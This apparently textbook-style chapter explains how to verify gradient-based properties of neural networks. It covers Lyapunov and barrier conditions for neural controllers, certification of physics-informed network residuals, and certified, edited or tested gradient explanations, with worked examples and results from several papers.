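A rule that the score must never fall as income rises, or must not change too steeply, concerns only a network's derivatives. When a network controls a machine, engineers often need a condition that multiplies a gradient by the machine's equations of motion. With such a condition they can prove something about the machine's whole future, which they can't do with the ten ACAS Xu properties because each one concerns a single advisory.

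### A quantity that keeps falling

A controller π receives the state x of a machine, such as its position, speed and tilt, and returns a command. The state then changes at the rate

ẋ = g(x, π(x)),

where the dot stands for the derivative with respect to time and g describes the physics. Suppose the machine should settle at a target state x*. A Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, is a function V of the state that meets three conditions in a region around x*:

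- V(x*) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 at every other state;
- ∇V(x)·g(x, π(x)) < 0 at every other state.

By the chain rule, the product in the third condition is the rate at which V changes as the machine moves. V therefore keeps falling until the machine reaches its target, much as a ball loses energy as it rolls around a bowl with friction.

Each condition concerns one state at a time, but together they constrain whole trajectories. If ρ is small enough that the states with V(x) < ρ all lie well inside the region, a machine that starts in this set can't leave it, because V would first have to rise to ρ. The machine approaches x* as V falls towards 0. With a slightly stronger third condition, ∇V·g ≤ −κV for some κ > 0, V after time t is at most e^(−κt) times its starting value. The verifier never has to follow the machine step by step, which was the main difficulty with the aircraft system's closed loop.

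Take a balancing device with tilt x, which grows by itself unless a motor pushes back with a force of at most 1:

ẋ = x + π(x), with π(x) = 1 − ReLU(2x + 1) + ReLU(2x − 1).

This small network π returns −2x, clipped to [−1, 1]. With V(x) = x², the rate of change of V is 2x(x + π(x)).

| Tilt x | Command π(x) | ẋ | V | Rate of change of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.04 | −0.08 |
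| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 0.8 | −1 | −0.2 | 0.64 | −0.32 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.2 | −1 | 0.2 | 1.44 | 0.48 |

The rate is negative for every tilt between −1 and 1 except 0, so the device returns upright from anywhere in that range. At a tilt of 1, the motor can only just hold the device, and beyond that it falls. For tilts up to 0.8, the stronger condition holds with κ = 0.5. A device that starts at 0.8 therefore has V ≤ 0.64·e⁻² ≈ 0.087 after four seconds, so its tilt is below 0.3. The actual tilt by then is about 0.02, well below this bound.

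### A boundary that the machine never crosses

Sometimes the machine doesn't have to settle anywhere and only has to stay out of danger. A barrier function B expresses this. It must be negative at every unsafe state, and wherever B(x) ≥ 0 it must satisfy

∇B(x)·g(x, π(x)) ≥ −α(B(x)).

Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as multiplication by a positive constant. The condition allows B to fall, but only slowly when B is close to 0. With α(B) = B, B after time t is at least e^(−t) times its starting value. A machine that starts where B is positive therefore keeps B positive and never reaches an unsafe state.

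Suppose the balancing device has a new controller that saves power. The controller applies no force until the tilt reaches 0.5, then pushes back with force 4(x − 0.5), up to the limit of 1, and does the same for tilts in the other direction. A device that starts at a tilt of 0.1 now drifts outwards and settles at 2/3. The upright position has no Lyapunov function, because the device doesn't return there.

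If tilts beyond 0.9 are unsafe, B(x) = 0.81 − x² proves that the device never reaches them. The condition is tightest at a tilt of 0.5, where the motor is just about to start. The tilt grows at a rate of 0.5 there, so B falls at a rate of 0.5. This is within the limit of 0.56, the value of B at that tilt.

### Models that move in steps

Many controllers run on a computer that reads the state and updates its command at fixed intervals. An engineer can then describe the machine by a function that returns the next state x⁺ instead of a rate of change. The Lyapunov condition becomes

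V(x⁺) − V(x) < 0,

and contains no gradient. A verifier can join the controller, the model of the machine and two copies of V into one large network and check the sign of its output. The same requirement, that the device return upright, is thus a gradient property under one model and an output property under the other.

The two versions can give different answers about the same controller. Suppose the computer updates the first controller's command every 0.1 seconds and the motor holds it in between. At small tilts, each step multiplies x by 0.895 and reduces V by about 20%. If the computer updates every 1.5 seconds instead, a device at a tilt of 0.2 overshoots to about −0.5 by the next update, and V rises from 0.04 to 0.25. The continuous-time proof doesn't cover this computer, because it assumes that the command changes at every instant. A proof in steps, however, covers the state only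 at the updates, so a vehicle could clip the corner of an obstacle between two of them.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) similarly removes a gradient from a condition called contraction, under which any two trajectories approach each other. The usual condition involves the Jacobian of the dynamics. The paper's version requires the distance between two nearby states, x and x + δ, to shrink by a fixed factor in each step, so it works even if the dynamics have kinks.

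The measure of distance may have to depend on the state. In the balancing device, two tilts between 0.5 and 1 both eventually return to 0, but they first move apart because the motor is at its limit and pushes both back equally hard. Ordinary distance doesn't work there, so the specification includes a function M(x) that determines how to measure distance near each state.

### Fitting the conditions into a box

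The Lyapunov argument applies to a set of the form V(x) < ρ, which usually has a curved boundary, but α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as preconditions. One could require V to fall throughout a box and then look for the largest such set inside it. Li and colleagues consider this too conservative, and it would fail for the balancing device on the box [−1.2, 1.2] because V rises near the ends.

They move the curved set into the postcondition instead. For models that move in steps, the verifier must prove for every x in the box that

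(V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ lies in the box) or V(x) ≥ ρ.

States outside the curved set satisfy the second alternative, so nothing else is required of them. From a state inside the set, the machine must move to a state in the box with a smaller V. That state is also inside the set, so the machine never leaves it.

An additional difficulty in continuous time is that the curved set may reach the edge of the box, where the machine could leave the region that the verifier has checked. Li and colleagues therefore require the motion to point inwards, or at least along the edge, at every point on the edge where V is at most a chosen level c₂.

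Second, the proof fails near the target. For the balancing device, the rate of change of V at small tilts is 2x·(−x), which is never positive. For x in [−0.1, 0.1], however, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.02. Smaller boxes lower this bound, but it stays above 0 for every box around the target.

The continuous-time specification therefore exempts states where V is below a small level c₁. A proof then shows that every trajectory from the larger set reaches this small set in finite time and stays there. With c₁ = 0.0001, the balancing device ends up within 0.01 of upright. Determining whether it settles at exactly 0 requires a separate argument.

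The tutorial's introductory example instead allows a small error, requiring proof only that V(x⁺) is at most 0.9·V(x) + 0.000001. If this holds at every step, V falls to about 0.00001 but not necessarily to 0.

### How the verifier obtains the gradient

α,β-CROWN represents a function as a computation graph, in which each node performs one simple operation and passes the result on. The controller, the equations of motion and V are all parts of the same graph. To get ∇V, the program adds the backward pass from the income example to this graph, with a node for the local derivative of each operation. The verifier can then bound these nodes over a whole set of states like any others.

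The user doesn't have to write these nodes. In Li and colleagues' code for a Lyapunov check, a single placeholder operation marks where ∇V is used, and the library expands it. The graph then multiplies ∇V by the equations of motion and returns V and its rate of change, so the gradient property can be verified as an output property of a larger network.

The larger graph is harder to bound because it contains many products of two uncertain quantities. Suppose a lies between ℓₐ and uₐ, and b is at least ℓ_b. Then (uₐ − a)(b − ℓ_b) can't be negative, and multiplying it out gives an upper limit on ab that is linear in a and b:

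ab ≤ ℓ_b·a + uₐ·b − uₐ·ℓ_b.

The other combinations of limits give a second upper limit and two lower ones. The four limits together are called the McCormick envelope. For the product x(1 − x) on [0, 1], the two upper limits are 1 − x and x. Each reaches 1, which is no better than interval arithmetic, but their average is also an upper limit and equals 0.5 everywhere. The true maximum is 0.25, and splitting the range brings the limit closer to it.

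### A study of barrier functions

In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues use these envelopes to check barrier functions represented by tanh networks. They replace the interval bounds on gradients from the income example with linear bounds. The method starts with the Jacobian of the last layer and multiplies it by the Jacobians of the earlier layers one at a time. After each multiplication, it bounds the products above and below by linear functions, always using the average of the two envelopes. This gives linear upper and lower bounds on every entry of ∇B.

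The equations of motion also need linear limits, which the method gets from a first-order Taylor expansion (a linear approximation around one point) plus a guaranteed limit on the error. For example, sin θ differs from θ by less than 0.0002 when θ is between −0.1 and 0.1 radians. The method then applies the envelope again to combine the limits on ∇B with those on the motion, which turns the barrier condition into one linear inequality on each piece of the state space. The pieces are triangles in two dimensions and simplices, the equivalent shapes, in higher dimensions. If the linear limits neither prove nor refute the condition on a piece, the method cuts the piece across its longest edge.

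The six test systems have two to four state variables. They include a cart that balances a pole and must stay within two metres of the centre, an aircraft that flies around a circular obstacle, and several two-dimensional systems with forbidden regions. The baseline is dReal, a general-purpose solver for formulas over real numbers, and it received the same networks.

| Layer widths | Time | Pieces examined | dReal |
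|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 seconds | 1,432 | 635 seconds |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 seconds | 3,554 | 1,820 seconds |
| 64, 64 | 25 seconds | 25,446 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 seconds | 9,142 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 seconds | 4,608 | no result |
| 64, 64 | 36 minutes | 3,026,098 | no result |

The method proved the conditions on the entire state space in all six cases. It ran on a consumer graphics card with 6 GB of memory, so its speed doesn't depend on expensive hardware. Four of the networks have the same layer widths, but the number of pieces the proofs required ranges from about 1,400 to three million. As with the image classifiers, the amount of computation depends less on the network's size than on the problem, in this case the system and how close the barrier condition comes to failing. Vertovec and colleagues report that the method makes the most cuts where the condition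 or B itself is close to zero.

For systems with a control input, Vertovec and colleagues require only that, at each state, at least one permitted command satisfies the barrier condition, so the proof doesn't concern a particular controller. Because the rate of change of B is linear in the command, the best command is always at one of its limits, such as full force to the left or to the right. The proof shows that a safe command always exists, but another program has to choose it, such as a safety filter that overrides the controller when its command would violate the condition.

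The formula they check also has a gap at the outer edge of the state space. For example, suppose a machine always moves right at speed 1, and [−1, 1] is both its state space and its safe set. The constant function B = 1 satisfies every condition in the formula, but the machine leaves the interval within two seconds. For the cart, the state space ends at a pole angle of 30 degrees, and the formula doesn't require B to be negative there. If B is positive at that edge, the pole could tip past 30 degrees, where nothing has been proved. The edge condition Li and colleagues use would close this gap, as would a barrier that is negative along the whole edge.

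### The Lyapunov benchmark in the 2025 competition

The annual competition includes a stability benchmark for a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) moving in a vertical plane. Kaulen and colleagues list six inputs and only 275 weights for the benchmark, but its precondition covers a whole region of flight states.

The designers also simplified the physics by training a small ReLU network to approximate the quadrotor's motion, because the exact equations involve sines and cosines, which many competing tools can't handle. The verifier receives this network together with the controller and V. A proof therefore applies to a quadrotor that moves as the small network predicts, and someone has to check separately how closely a real quadrotor matches those predictions.

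Each query covers a randomly chosen ring of states with c₁ < V(x) < c₂. This is a good way to create many test problems, but a proof for one ring doesn't cover states outside it. To prove that the drone returns to its target from a distance, the rings would have to cover every level of V down to a small set around the target.

α,β-CROWN's developers report that a method they added in 2025 can more than halve both the size of such problems and the total running time. The method uses the linear bounds from bound propagation to remove parts of a box where the requirement is already proved, so the verifier only has to check the rest.

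### Networks that solve differential equations

Gradients also appear in specifications for physics-informed neural networks (PINNs). Many physical processes obey a partial differential equation, which relates a quantity to its rates of change in time and space. Numerical solvers can be slow, so researchers train a network u(t, x) to return the quantity directly for any time and place. In one example that models how pollutants spread in groundwater, the solver takes about a minute per point, while the network takes less than three milliseconds.

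Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, ask whether such a network really satisfies its equation. One of their cases is Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow. The network's residual is what remains when one substitutes it into the equation:

r(t, x) = ∂u/∂t + u·∂u/∂x − (0.01/π)·∂²u/∂x².

An exact solution has r = 0 everywhere. The specification has three parts, each with its own tolerance. At the start, u must be close to the given initial values. At the edges of the space, u must be close to the boundary values. For every time from 0 to 1 and every position from −1 to 1, r² must be at most ε. The third part is easy to write as a global property because its precondition is a two-dimensional box.

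The boundary condition can also compare the network at two inputs. In the Schrödinger equation that Eiras and colleagues use, the solution must match at both ends of the space, so the network must have nearly the same value and slope at x = −5 and x = 5.

### Second derivatives

The last term of the residual contains a second derivative. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists, and the network can't represent this term properly. PINNs therefore use smooth activations, and all four in the study use tanh.

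For a layer with weights W, inputs z and activation σ, let y = Wz + b be the values going into the activation. If z′ and z″ are the first and second derivatives of the layer's inputs with respect to x, its outputs have the derivatives

first: σ′(y)·Wz′

second: σ″(y)·(Wz′)² + σ′(y)·Wz″.

The second derivative contains the square of the first derivative, so any uncertainty about the first derivative grows. It grows again when the result enters the next layer.

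∂-CROWN, built by Eiras and colleagues, bounds σ′ and σ″ with straight lines and the products with McCormick envelopes. For each y in these formulas, it substitutes the linear bounds in t and x that it has already computed, rather than tracing y through all the earlier layers again as a full backward pass would. The amount of computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of layers rather than to its square.

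The bounds are still very loose over the whole domain, so the program samples the residual to estimate its range, finds the piece of the domain whose bounds exceed this estimate most, and splits it. It repeats this up to two million times. The table gives the largest squared residual found by random sampling and the upper bound proved by ∂-CROWN.

| Equation | Hidden layers | 10,000 samples | 1 million samples | Proved limit | Time |
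|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 8 of 20 neurons | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 3.2 days |
| Schrödinger | 5 of 100 | 0.00073 | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn (separation of alloys) | 6 of 40 | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 7.8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption (groundwater) | 7 of 40 | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

The groundwater network looks excellent when tested at 10,000 points, but the largest squared residual is about 19,000 times higher when it is tested at a million. Eiras and colleagues conclude that the network failed to learn the solution. The proof bounds the squared residual at 21.34 across the whole domain.

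The times are for a laptop processor, and almost all of the computing time is spent on the residual. The initial and boundary conditions took at most 40 minutes each. For Burgers' equation, Eiras and colleagues also compared three methods with a time limit of about three hours. With ∂-CROWN, they proved that the squared residual is at most 13. The upper bound was 178 with a full backward pass and 2,780 with interval arithmetic. Even the best of these bounds is about 700 times the largest value found by sampling, so the remaining days of splitting were necessary.

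### A small residual and a wrong solution

Someone who uses a PINN cares about the error in u, and a small residual doesn't always mean a small error. Take the equation u′ = 10u with u(0) = 0, whose only solution is u = 0. The function

u(x) = 0.0001·(e^(10x) − 1)

has the right initial value, and its residual u′ − 10u is just 0.001 everywhere. At x = 1, however, it has reached 2.2. The equation amplifies small errors, so a tolerance that looks strict permits a useless answer. For u′ = −10u, the same residual could never cause an error above 0.0001.

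For the Allen–Cahn equation, by contrast, the squared residual reaches almost 11, but the average error of the solution is 0.0079. A large residual in a small area may have little effect on the solution elsewhere, or the average may hide a large local error.

Eiras and colleagues state that their method gives no formal guarantee about the error in u. They note that residuals from different equations aren't comparable, and they report residual limits without setting a tolerance that would separate good networks from bad ones. To test how residuals relate to errors, they saved the Burgers network at different stages of training and compared each version with a numerical solver at a million points. Networks with smaller maximum residuals tended to have smaller maximum errors. This supports a link between the two for Burgers' equation, but turning a residual limit into an error limit requires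 a mathematical result about the particular equation, and such results exist only for some equations.

### When the equations are wrong

All these proofs depend on the equations used to model the system. Suppose the balancing device tips 30% faster than the model assumes, so that ẋ = 1.3x + π(x). At a tilt of 0.8, the motor's full force of 1 cannot overcome the push of 1.04, and the device falls over. The proof is still correct for the original equation, but it does not apply to this device.

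Engineers can allow for such errors by adding an unknown disturbance w to the equation and requiring the condition to hold for every w in a given range. If w lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the first controller of the balancing device still reduces a tilt of 0.8 at a rate of at least 0.1. The disturbance can keep the device from settling at 0, but the device ends up within 0.1 of upright. This version also covers a device that tips 10% faster, because the additional push at a tilt of 0.8 is only 0.08. A 30% error adds 0.24, which is too much.

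Li and colleagues give a general version for models that move in steps. The verifier treats the disturbance as an additional input and proves that

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w),

where ψ(w) measures the strength of the disturbance and never exceeds a limit v. If v is at most κρ, a state with V ≤ ρ leads to one with V ≤ (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ, so the machine stays in the set. The limit v is itself an assumption. For a drone it might come from wind measurements, and a gust stronger than any in the data would break it.

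### The cost of additional state variables

The proofs also hold only inside the chosen region, and enlarging the region or adding state variables quickly increases the computation needed. If a verifier cut every axis into 100 parts, two state variables would give 10,000 boxes and six would give a trillion. Verifiers therefore cut only where the bounds are too loose. α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. To choose which side of a box to cut, it multiplies the length of each side by the slope of the current linear bound in that direction, so it leaves a long side whole if the bound hardly changes along it.

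This helps most when the condition comes close to failing in only a small part of the region, because the verifier has to make small pieces wherever that happens. The four PINNs have only two inputs each, and their proofs took between three days and four weeks. Eiras and colleagues wanted to include equations with more dimensions but found neither trained networks nor training code for them. They expect equations with higher derivatives to be harder too, since each additional derivative makes the graph deeper.

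Developers can also train the networks to make the proof easier. The bounds from bound propagation are differentiable functions of the weights, so training can move the guaranteed bounds towards satisfying the condition instead of only correcting violations at sampled points. The program divides the region into boxes, penalises every box whose bound is on the wrong side of zero, and splits the boxes where this persists into smaller ones. Li and colleagues report that, for the planar quadrotor, a model trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

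## Gradient-based explanations: requirements on what a prediction depends on

In a controller's proof, the gradient is one term in a condition on the machine's motion. Many developers also use gradients to explain predictions to people. When a bank's network refuses a loan, the derivatives of the score show which facts about the applicant would change the score most. The bank may then want to set requirements for the explanation, for example that the applicant's sex has almost no weight.

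### From a gradient to an explanation

The simplest explanation is the input gradient, the derivatives of the predicted class's score with respect to every input. Features with larger absolute values count as more important. But a derivative describes only very small changes, which can mislead. Suppose a lending score is

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁) + 0.1·x₂,

where x₁ is income and x₂ is savings, in suitable units. The score rises with income until x₁ reaches 1 and then stays flat. An applicant at (2, 1) scores 1.1, and the gradient there is (0, 0.1). Income appears irrelevant, yet someone with the same savings and no income would score only 0.1.

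Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input x⁰ to x and multiplies by the distance covered:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) · ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x⁰ + t(x − x⁰)) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

With (0, 0) as the baseline, the derivative for income is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Income therefore gets 2 · 0.5 = 1 and savings get 0.1. These add up to 1.1, the difference in score between the applicant and the baseline. But the result depends on the baseline. If the line starts at (1, 0), income gets 0 again.

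Grad-CAM is for image classifiers. The last convolutional layer of such a network consists of channels, each a coarse grid of numbers that shows where in the image the network has detected some pattern. Let z_k be the grid for channel k. Its weight α_k is the average, over all cells of the grid, of the derivative of the class score with respect to that cell. The explanation is the heat map

L = Σ α_k·z_k, summed over all channels.

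If a channel for fins has weight 2 and a channel for coral has weight −1, a cell where those channels have values 3 and 1 gets a total of 2·3 − 1·1 = 5. Many programs then set cells with negative totals to zero.

### Stability and content

A specification can require an explanation g to be stable around an input x:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ ≤ τ.

A specification can also restrict the content of the explanation at x by requiring g(x) to lie in a set Q. For a protected feature a, Q might contain the gradients with −0.01 ≤ ∂f/∂x_a ≤ 0.01. For an image, the same limits could apply to every background pixel, if someone has marked the background.

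Neither requirement implies the other. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so its explanation is stable even if the model puts all its weight on sex.

### Certificates against manipulated explanations

Unstable explanations are vulnerable to manipulation. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) cites attacks in which an imperceptible change to an input made an explanation highlight whatever features the attacker chose. Other attacks change the network's weights so that it stays accurate but its explanations are wrong for many inputs at once. A company could change its network this way to hide discrimination from an auditor.

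Wicker and colleagues bound how much such an attack can change the gradient. For each feature i, they compute a lower and an upper limit on the derivative over a box of inputs, a box of weights, or both. In the box of weights, each weight w can change by up to γ·|w|. An adversary can change entry i of the gradient by at most the difference between the two limits.

The calculation resembles the backward pass for the income network, except that the weights can now be intervals too. If one factor is a ± r and the other is b ± s, their product lies within

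ab ± (|a|·s + r·|b| + r·s).

For example, a weight of 2 ± 0.05 times a derivative of 3 ± 0.1 gives 6 ± 0.355, or 5.645 to 6.355. The true range starts at 5.655, so the limits are sound but slightly loose. The same formula works for whole matrices, and the full calculation takes about as much computation as four runs of the network.

The result is a box that contains every gradient the adversary can produce. If the adversary wants a particular explanation, the certificate uses the point of the box closest to that target. If even this point is too far away to count as a success, no attack can work. In the small network from the introduction, the gradient on the unit square lies in [−1, 2] × [0, 3]. An adversary who wants the explanation (3, 0), which gives all the importance to x₁, can get no closer than (2, 0), a mean squared error of 0.5. If success means an error of at most 0.1, the network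 is certified for the whole square. If the adversary only wants to change the explanation as much as possible, the certificate uses the corner of the box farthest from the original explanation.

Wicker and colleagues also add the total width of the box that bounds the gradient to the training loss. If that width fell to zero, the gradient would be constant over the box of inputs, so the network would be linear there. A heavy penalty therefore pushes the network towards a linear classifier, which may be too simple for the task.

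| Dataset | Prediction | Reported loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | None |
| German Credit | Good or bad credit risk | None |
| MNIST | Handwritten digit | About 2% for each 0.01 added to the training radius |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Pneumonia on a chest X-ray | 3% |
| DermaMNIST | Skin condition | 5% |
| BloodMNIST | Blood disorder | 20% |

Of the training methods compared, only this one produced certificates on all six datasets. In the two financial tasks, the adversary tried to push gender into the five most important features. For the digits and the main medical tests, the adversary tried to move the highlighted area into a corner of the image. A fully connected digit network got a certificate for the entire range of pixel values, so no image can make its explanation highlight a corner.

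The medical networks had to withstand changes of up to 0.025 in each pixel value and 2.5% in each weight. In one task, the share of test images with a certificate against changed inputs rose from 0% to 73%, but with the 20% loss shown in the table. (This loss is for BloodMNIST according to the text, but for DermaMNIST according to a caption.) An ordinary pneumonia network resisted the attacks well but got no useful certificate. Perhaps its explanations are stable but the bounds are too loose to prove it.

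The method handled convolutional networks with just over half a million weights. It doesn't cover pooling or batch normalisation, and it can't handle networks such as VGG-16. The certificate for changed weights covers changes of up to 2.5%, and Wicker and colleagues point out that beyond the certified range some set of weights can always corrupt the explanation.

They also tested whether stable explanations are more informative. They altered the labels in the financial data to favour the majority group and trained networks on the altered data. As the bias grew, the share of the gradient on the sensitive feature rose much more clearly in networks trained for stability than in the others. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from two small datasets, and they warn against using it in place of a fairness audit.

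### Changing the weights to meet a gradient constraint

ProGrad, which Tao and Thakur introduced in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), changes a trained network's weights as little as possible so that the gradient at each listed input falls in a prescribed set. This set specifies what the explanation should contain, which a certificate of stability does not.

The exact problem is NP-hard. The gradient of a ReLU network is a product of weight matrices, so it contains products of unknowns if several layers can change. Every ReLU also switches between slopes of 0 and 1 as the weights change. ProGrad avoids both difficulties:

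1. Choose the last few layers for editing and freeze the rest. Within the chosen layers, only the weights of the first one and the constants (biases) of all of them can change.
2. Run the network on each listed input and record which ReLUs are active.
3. Require every ReLU to stay in its recorded state for that input. With the other weights fixed, this is a list of linear inequalities.
4. Write the gradient in terms of the new weights. All the slopes are now constants and only one layer's weights are unknown, so the expression is linear.
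5. Give a linear programming solver the inequalities from step 3 and the constraints on the gradient, and ask for the smallest change that satisfies them all.

In the small network, let a and b be the weights from x₁ to the two ReLUs, both 1 at the start:

y = 2·ReLU(a·x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − ReLU(b·x₁ − x₂).

Suppose x₁ is a protected feature and its derivative at (1, 0.5) must be 0. Both ReLUs are active there, which requires a > 0 and b > 0.5. The derivative is 2a − b, which is currently 1. The smallest total change that makes it 0 is to lower a to 0.5 and leave b unchanged.

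The derivative is now 0 at (1, 0.5), but the output there has dropped from 1.5 to 0.5. ProGrad can prevent this with another linear constraint, because the output is also linear in the editable weights and biases once the pattern is fixed. More seriously, the edit guarantees nothing at other inputs. At (0.2, 0.9) the second ReLU is inactive and the derivative is 1. Even at x₂ = 0.5, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.5. A zero derivative for one applicant is therefore much weaker than individual fairness, which compares the applicant with someone whose protected attribute differs.

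In a ReLU network, the guarantee extends to the linear region around each listed point, since the gradient is constant there, but that region can be tiny. Tao and Thakur leave guarantees over chosen regions to future work. Fixing the ReLU states can also rule out the smallest suitable edit, or every suitable edit, so one may exist even if the solver finds none.

### ProGrad's results on images, sentences and a curve

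The image experiments used ResNet-152 and ResNet-50, two standard networks for ImageNet photographs. Tao and Thakur collected photographs that a network classified correctly until they added noise. In one example, the network labeled a noisy photograph of a stingray "coral reef", and the Grad-CAM heat map moved away from the animal. The edit had to bring each noisy image's map within ε of the clean image's map at every cell, with both maps rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

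The language experiments used small versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 to classify sentences as positive or negative. For each sentence that the small model misclassified, the edited model's Integrated Gradients had to match those of a larger model from the same family that classified the sentence correctly.

| Network | Listed inputs | ε | Constraints met before → after | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
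| ResNet-152 | 100 | 0.01 | 7.1% → 100% | 78.3% → 78.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 30.9% → 100% | 78.3% → 77.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 0.01 | 7.4% → 100% | 76.1% → 75.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 31.2% → 100% | 76.1% → 74.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 100 | 0.05 | 25.5% → 100% | 60.6% → 60.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 200 | 0.1 | 38.2% → 100% | 60.6% → 59.6% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 100 | 0.05 | 26.6% → 100% | 85.9% → 88.2% |
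| Qwen3, 1.7B | 200 | 0.1 | 35.7% → 100% | 85.9% → 88.1% |

The edits took between 9 and 32 minutes, except those for the lists of 1,000 images, which took almost four hours. Fine-tuning with a penalty met at most 34% of the constraints on images. On sentences, ordinary fine-tuning met 67% of the constraints in one case, but accuracy fell to 50.9%, about what a model gets by always giving the same answer.

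Tao and Thakur also tested the edited ResNet-152 on 4,000 similar images with other levels of noise. Even with a looser tolerance of 0.1, it met 42% of the constraints, compared with 33% before the edit. That is better than any of the fine-tuning methods, but far below the 100% it met on the listed images.

All these edits changed only the network's last layer. No ReLU follows it, so the gradient is linear in that layer's weights without fixing any ReLU states. The experiments therefore don't test that step, which is what makes edits to earlier layers possible. The edited network also detects the same features in the image or sentence as before and only weights them differently.

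A third experiment used the curve f(x) = −x·cos x + sin x for x between 0 and 3π. Its derivative is x·sin x, which always lies between −x and x. A tanh network trained on both the curve and its derivative broke these limits at 4.3% of 2,048 sample points. ProGrad removed every violation in ten seconds and also made the fit more accurate. The true derivative touches the limits at π/2, 3π/2 and 5π/2, so near those points a small error between samples could break them again. The derivative bounds used for monotonicity could check the points between samples.

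Tao and Thakur acknowledge that an attacker could use the same tool to tamper with a network's explanations. Their language model edits allowed each weight to change by up to 10, far outside the 2.5% that Wicker and colleagues certify.

### Do gradients show what a network relies on?

All of this assumes that features with large gradients matter more to the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested that assumption in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* They ranked the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient and made two new datasets, one with only the top-ranked pixels and one with only the bottom-ranked. They trained new networks on each. If the ranking is right, the networks trained on the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

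For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the reverse happened whenever less than 40% of the pixels remained. For a simpler network on a dataset of clothing images, ranking pixels by gradient did no better than ranking them randomly for most fractions of pixels kept, though it worked on house numbers. For networks trained to resist attacks, the gradient ranking worked reasonably well on all four datasets.

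A new network may use pixels that the original one ignored. Shah and colleagues argue that networks with similar architectures tend to learn similar classifiers, but they also built a dataset, BlockMNIST, that avoids the problem. In each image, a handwritten 0 or 1 is randomly placed in the top or bottom half, and a meaningless square pattern fills the other half. Standard networks classify 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blanking the pattern almost never changes their predictions. Yet their gradients highlight the pattern as well as the digit. When the digit is always in the top half, the gradients highlight only the digit.

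The function a + b shows how this can happen. In each input, one of the two numbers is the signal, either 1 or −1, and the other is 0, so the sum always has the sign of the signal. The gradient at the input (1, 0) is (1, 1), which makes the empty position look as important as the signal. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the explanation for one input also highlights places where the signal appears in other inputs. They prove that, for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, a solution of the kind training tends towards has this fault.

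One defence of gradients is that they correctly measure sensitivity. Drawing a digit over the meaningless pattern might well change the answer, so a large derivative there is correct, but it would be a mistake to read it as a record of what this particular prediction used. Plain gradients also pass some tests that more elaborate methods fail. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work on images in which randomising the network's weights or its training labels changed plain gradients but hardly changed Integrated Gradients. Gradients also work better in networks trained to resist attacks, so a developer can choose to train that way.

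Because sensitivity differs from reliance, a network that behaves as intended can violate a rule about gradients at listed inputs, and a network can satisfy such a rule even if it doesn't behave as intended. A standard BlockMNIST network, for example, ignores the meaningless pattern but would violate a rule against large gradients on it. The lending score at the start of this section depends heavily on income but would satisfy a rule against any gradient on income at (2, 1).

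### Explanations verified through outputs

Some recent methods drop the gradient and define an explanation by the outputs. An abductive explanation is a set A of features that is enough to guarantee the prediction:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in A: x′ gets the same label as x.

The set of all features always qualifies, so the aim is to find a set that stops qualifying if any feature is removed. The standard method goes through the features one at a time, letting each vary together with those already freed, and uses a verifier to check whether the label can change.

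De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, give an example of how verifier timeouts affect an explanation. A small network classifies a breast tumour from nine features. The verifier frees the first five, finds a counterexample for the sixth, times out on the seventh, frees the eighth and times out on the ninth. The usual explanation is then features 6, 7 and 9, although 7 and 9 are included only because the verifier timed out.

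They propose to record such features as "unknown" and let them vary in all later queries. In the example, feature 7 is recorded as unknown, and the verifier then finds counterexamples for features 8 and 9. The explanation grows to four features, but it separates the three with a demonstrated effect from the one in doubt. On a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs, the usual explanation covered much of the image, while the pixels with counterexamples formed a small group that pointed to a recognisable change in the digit.

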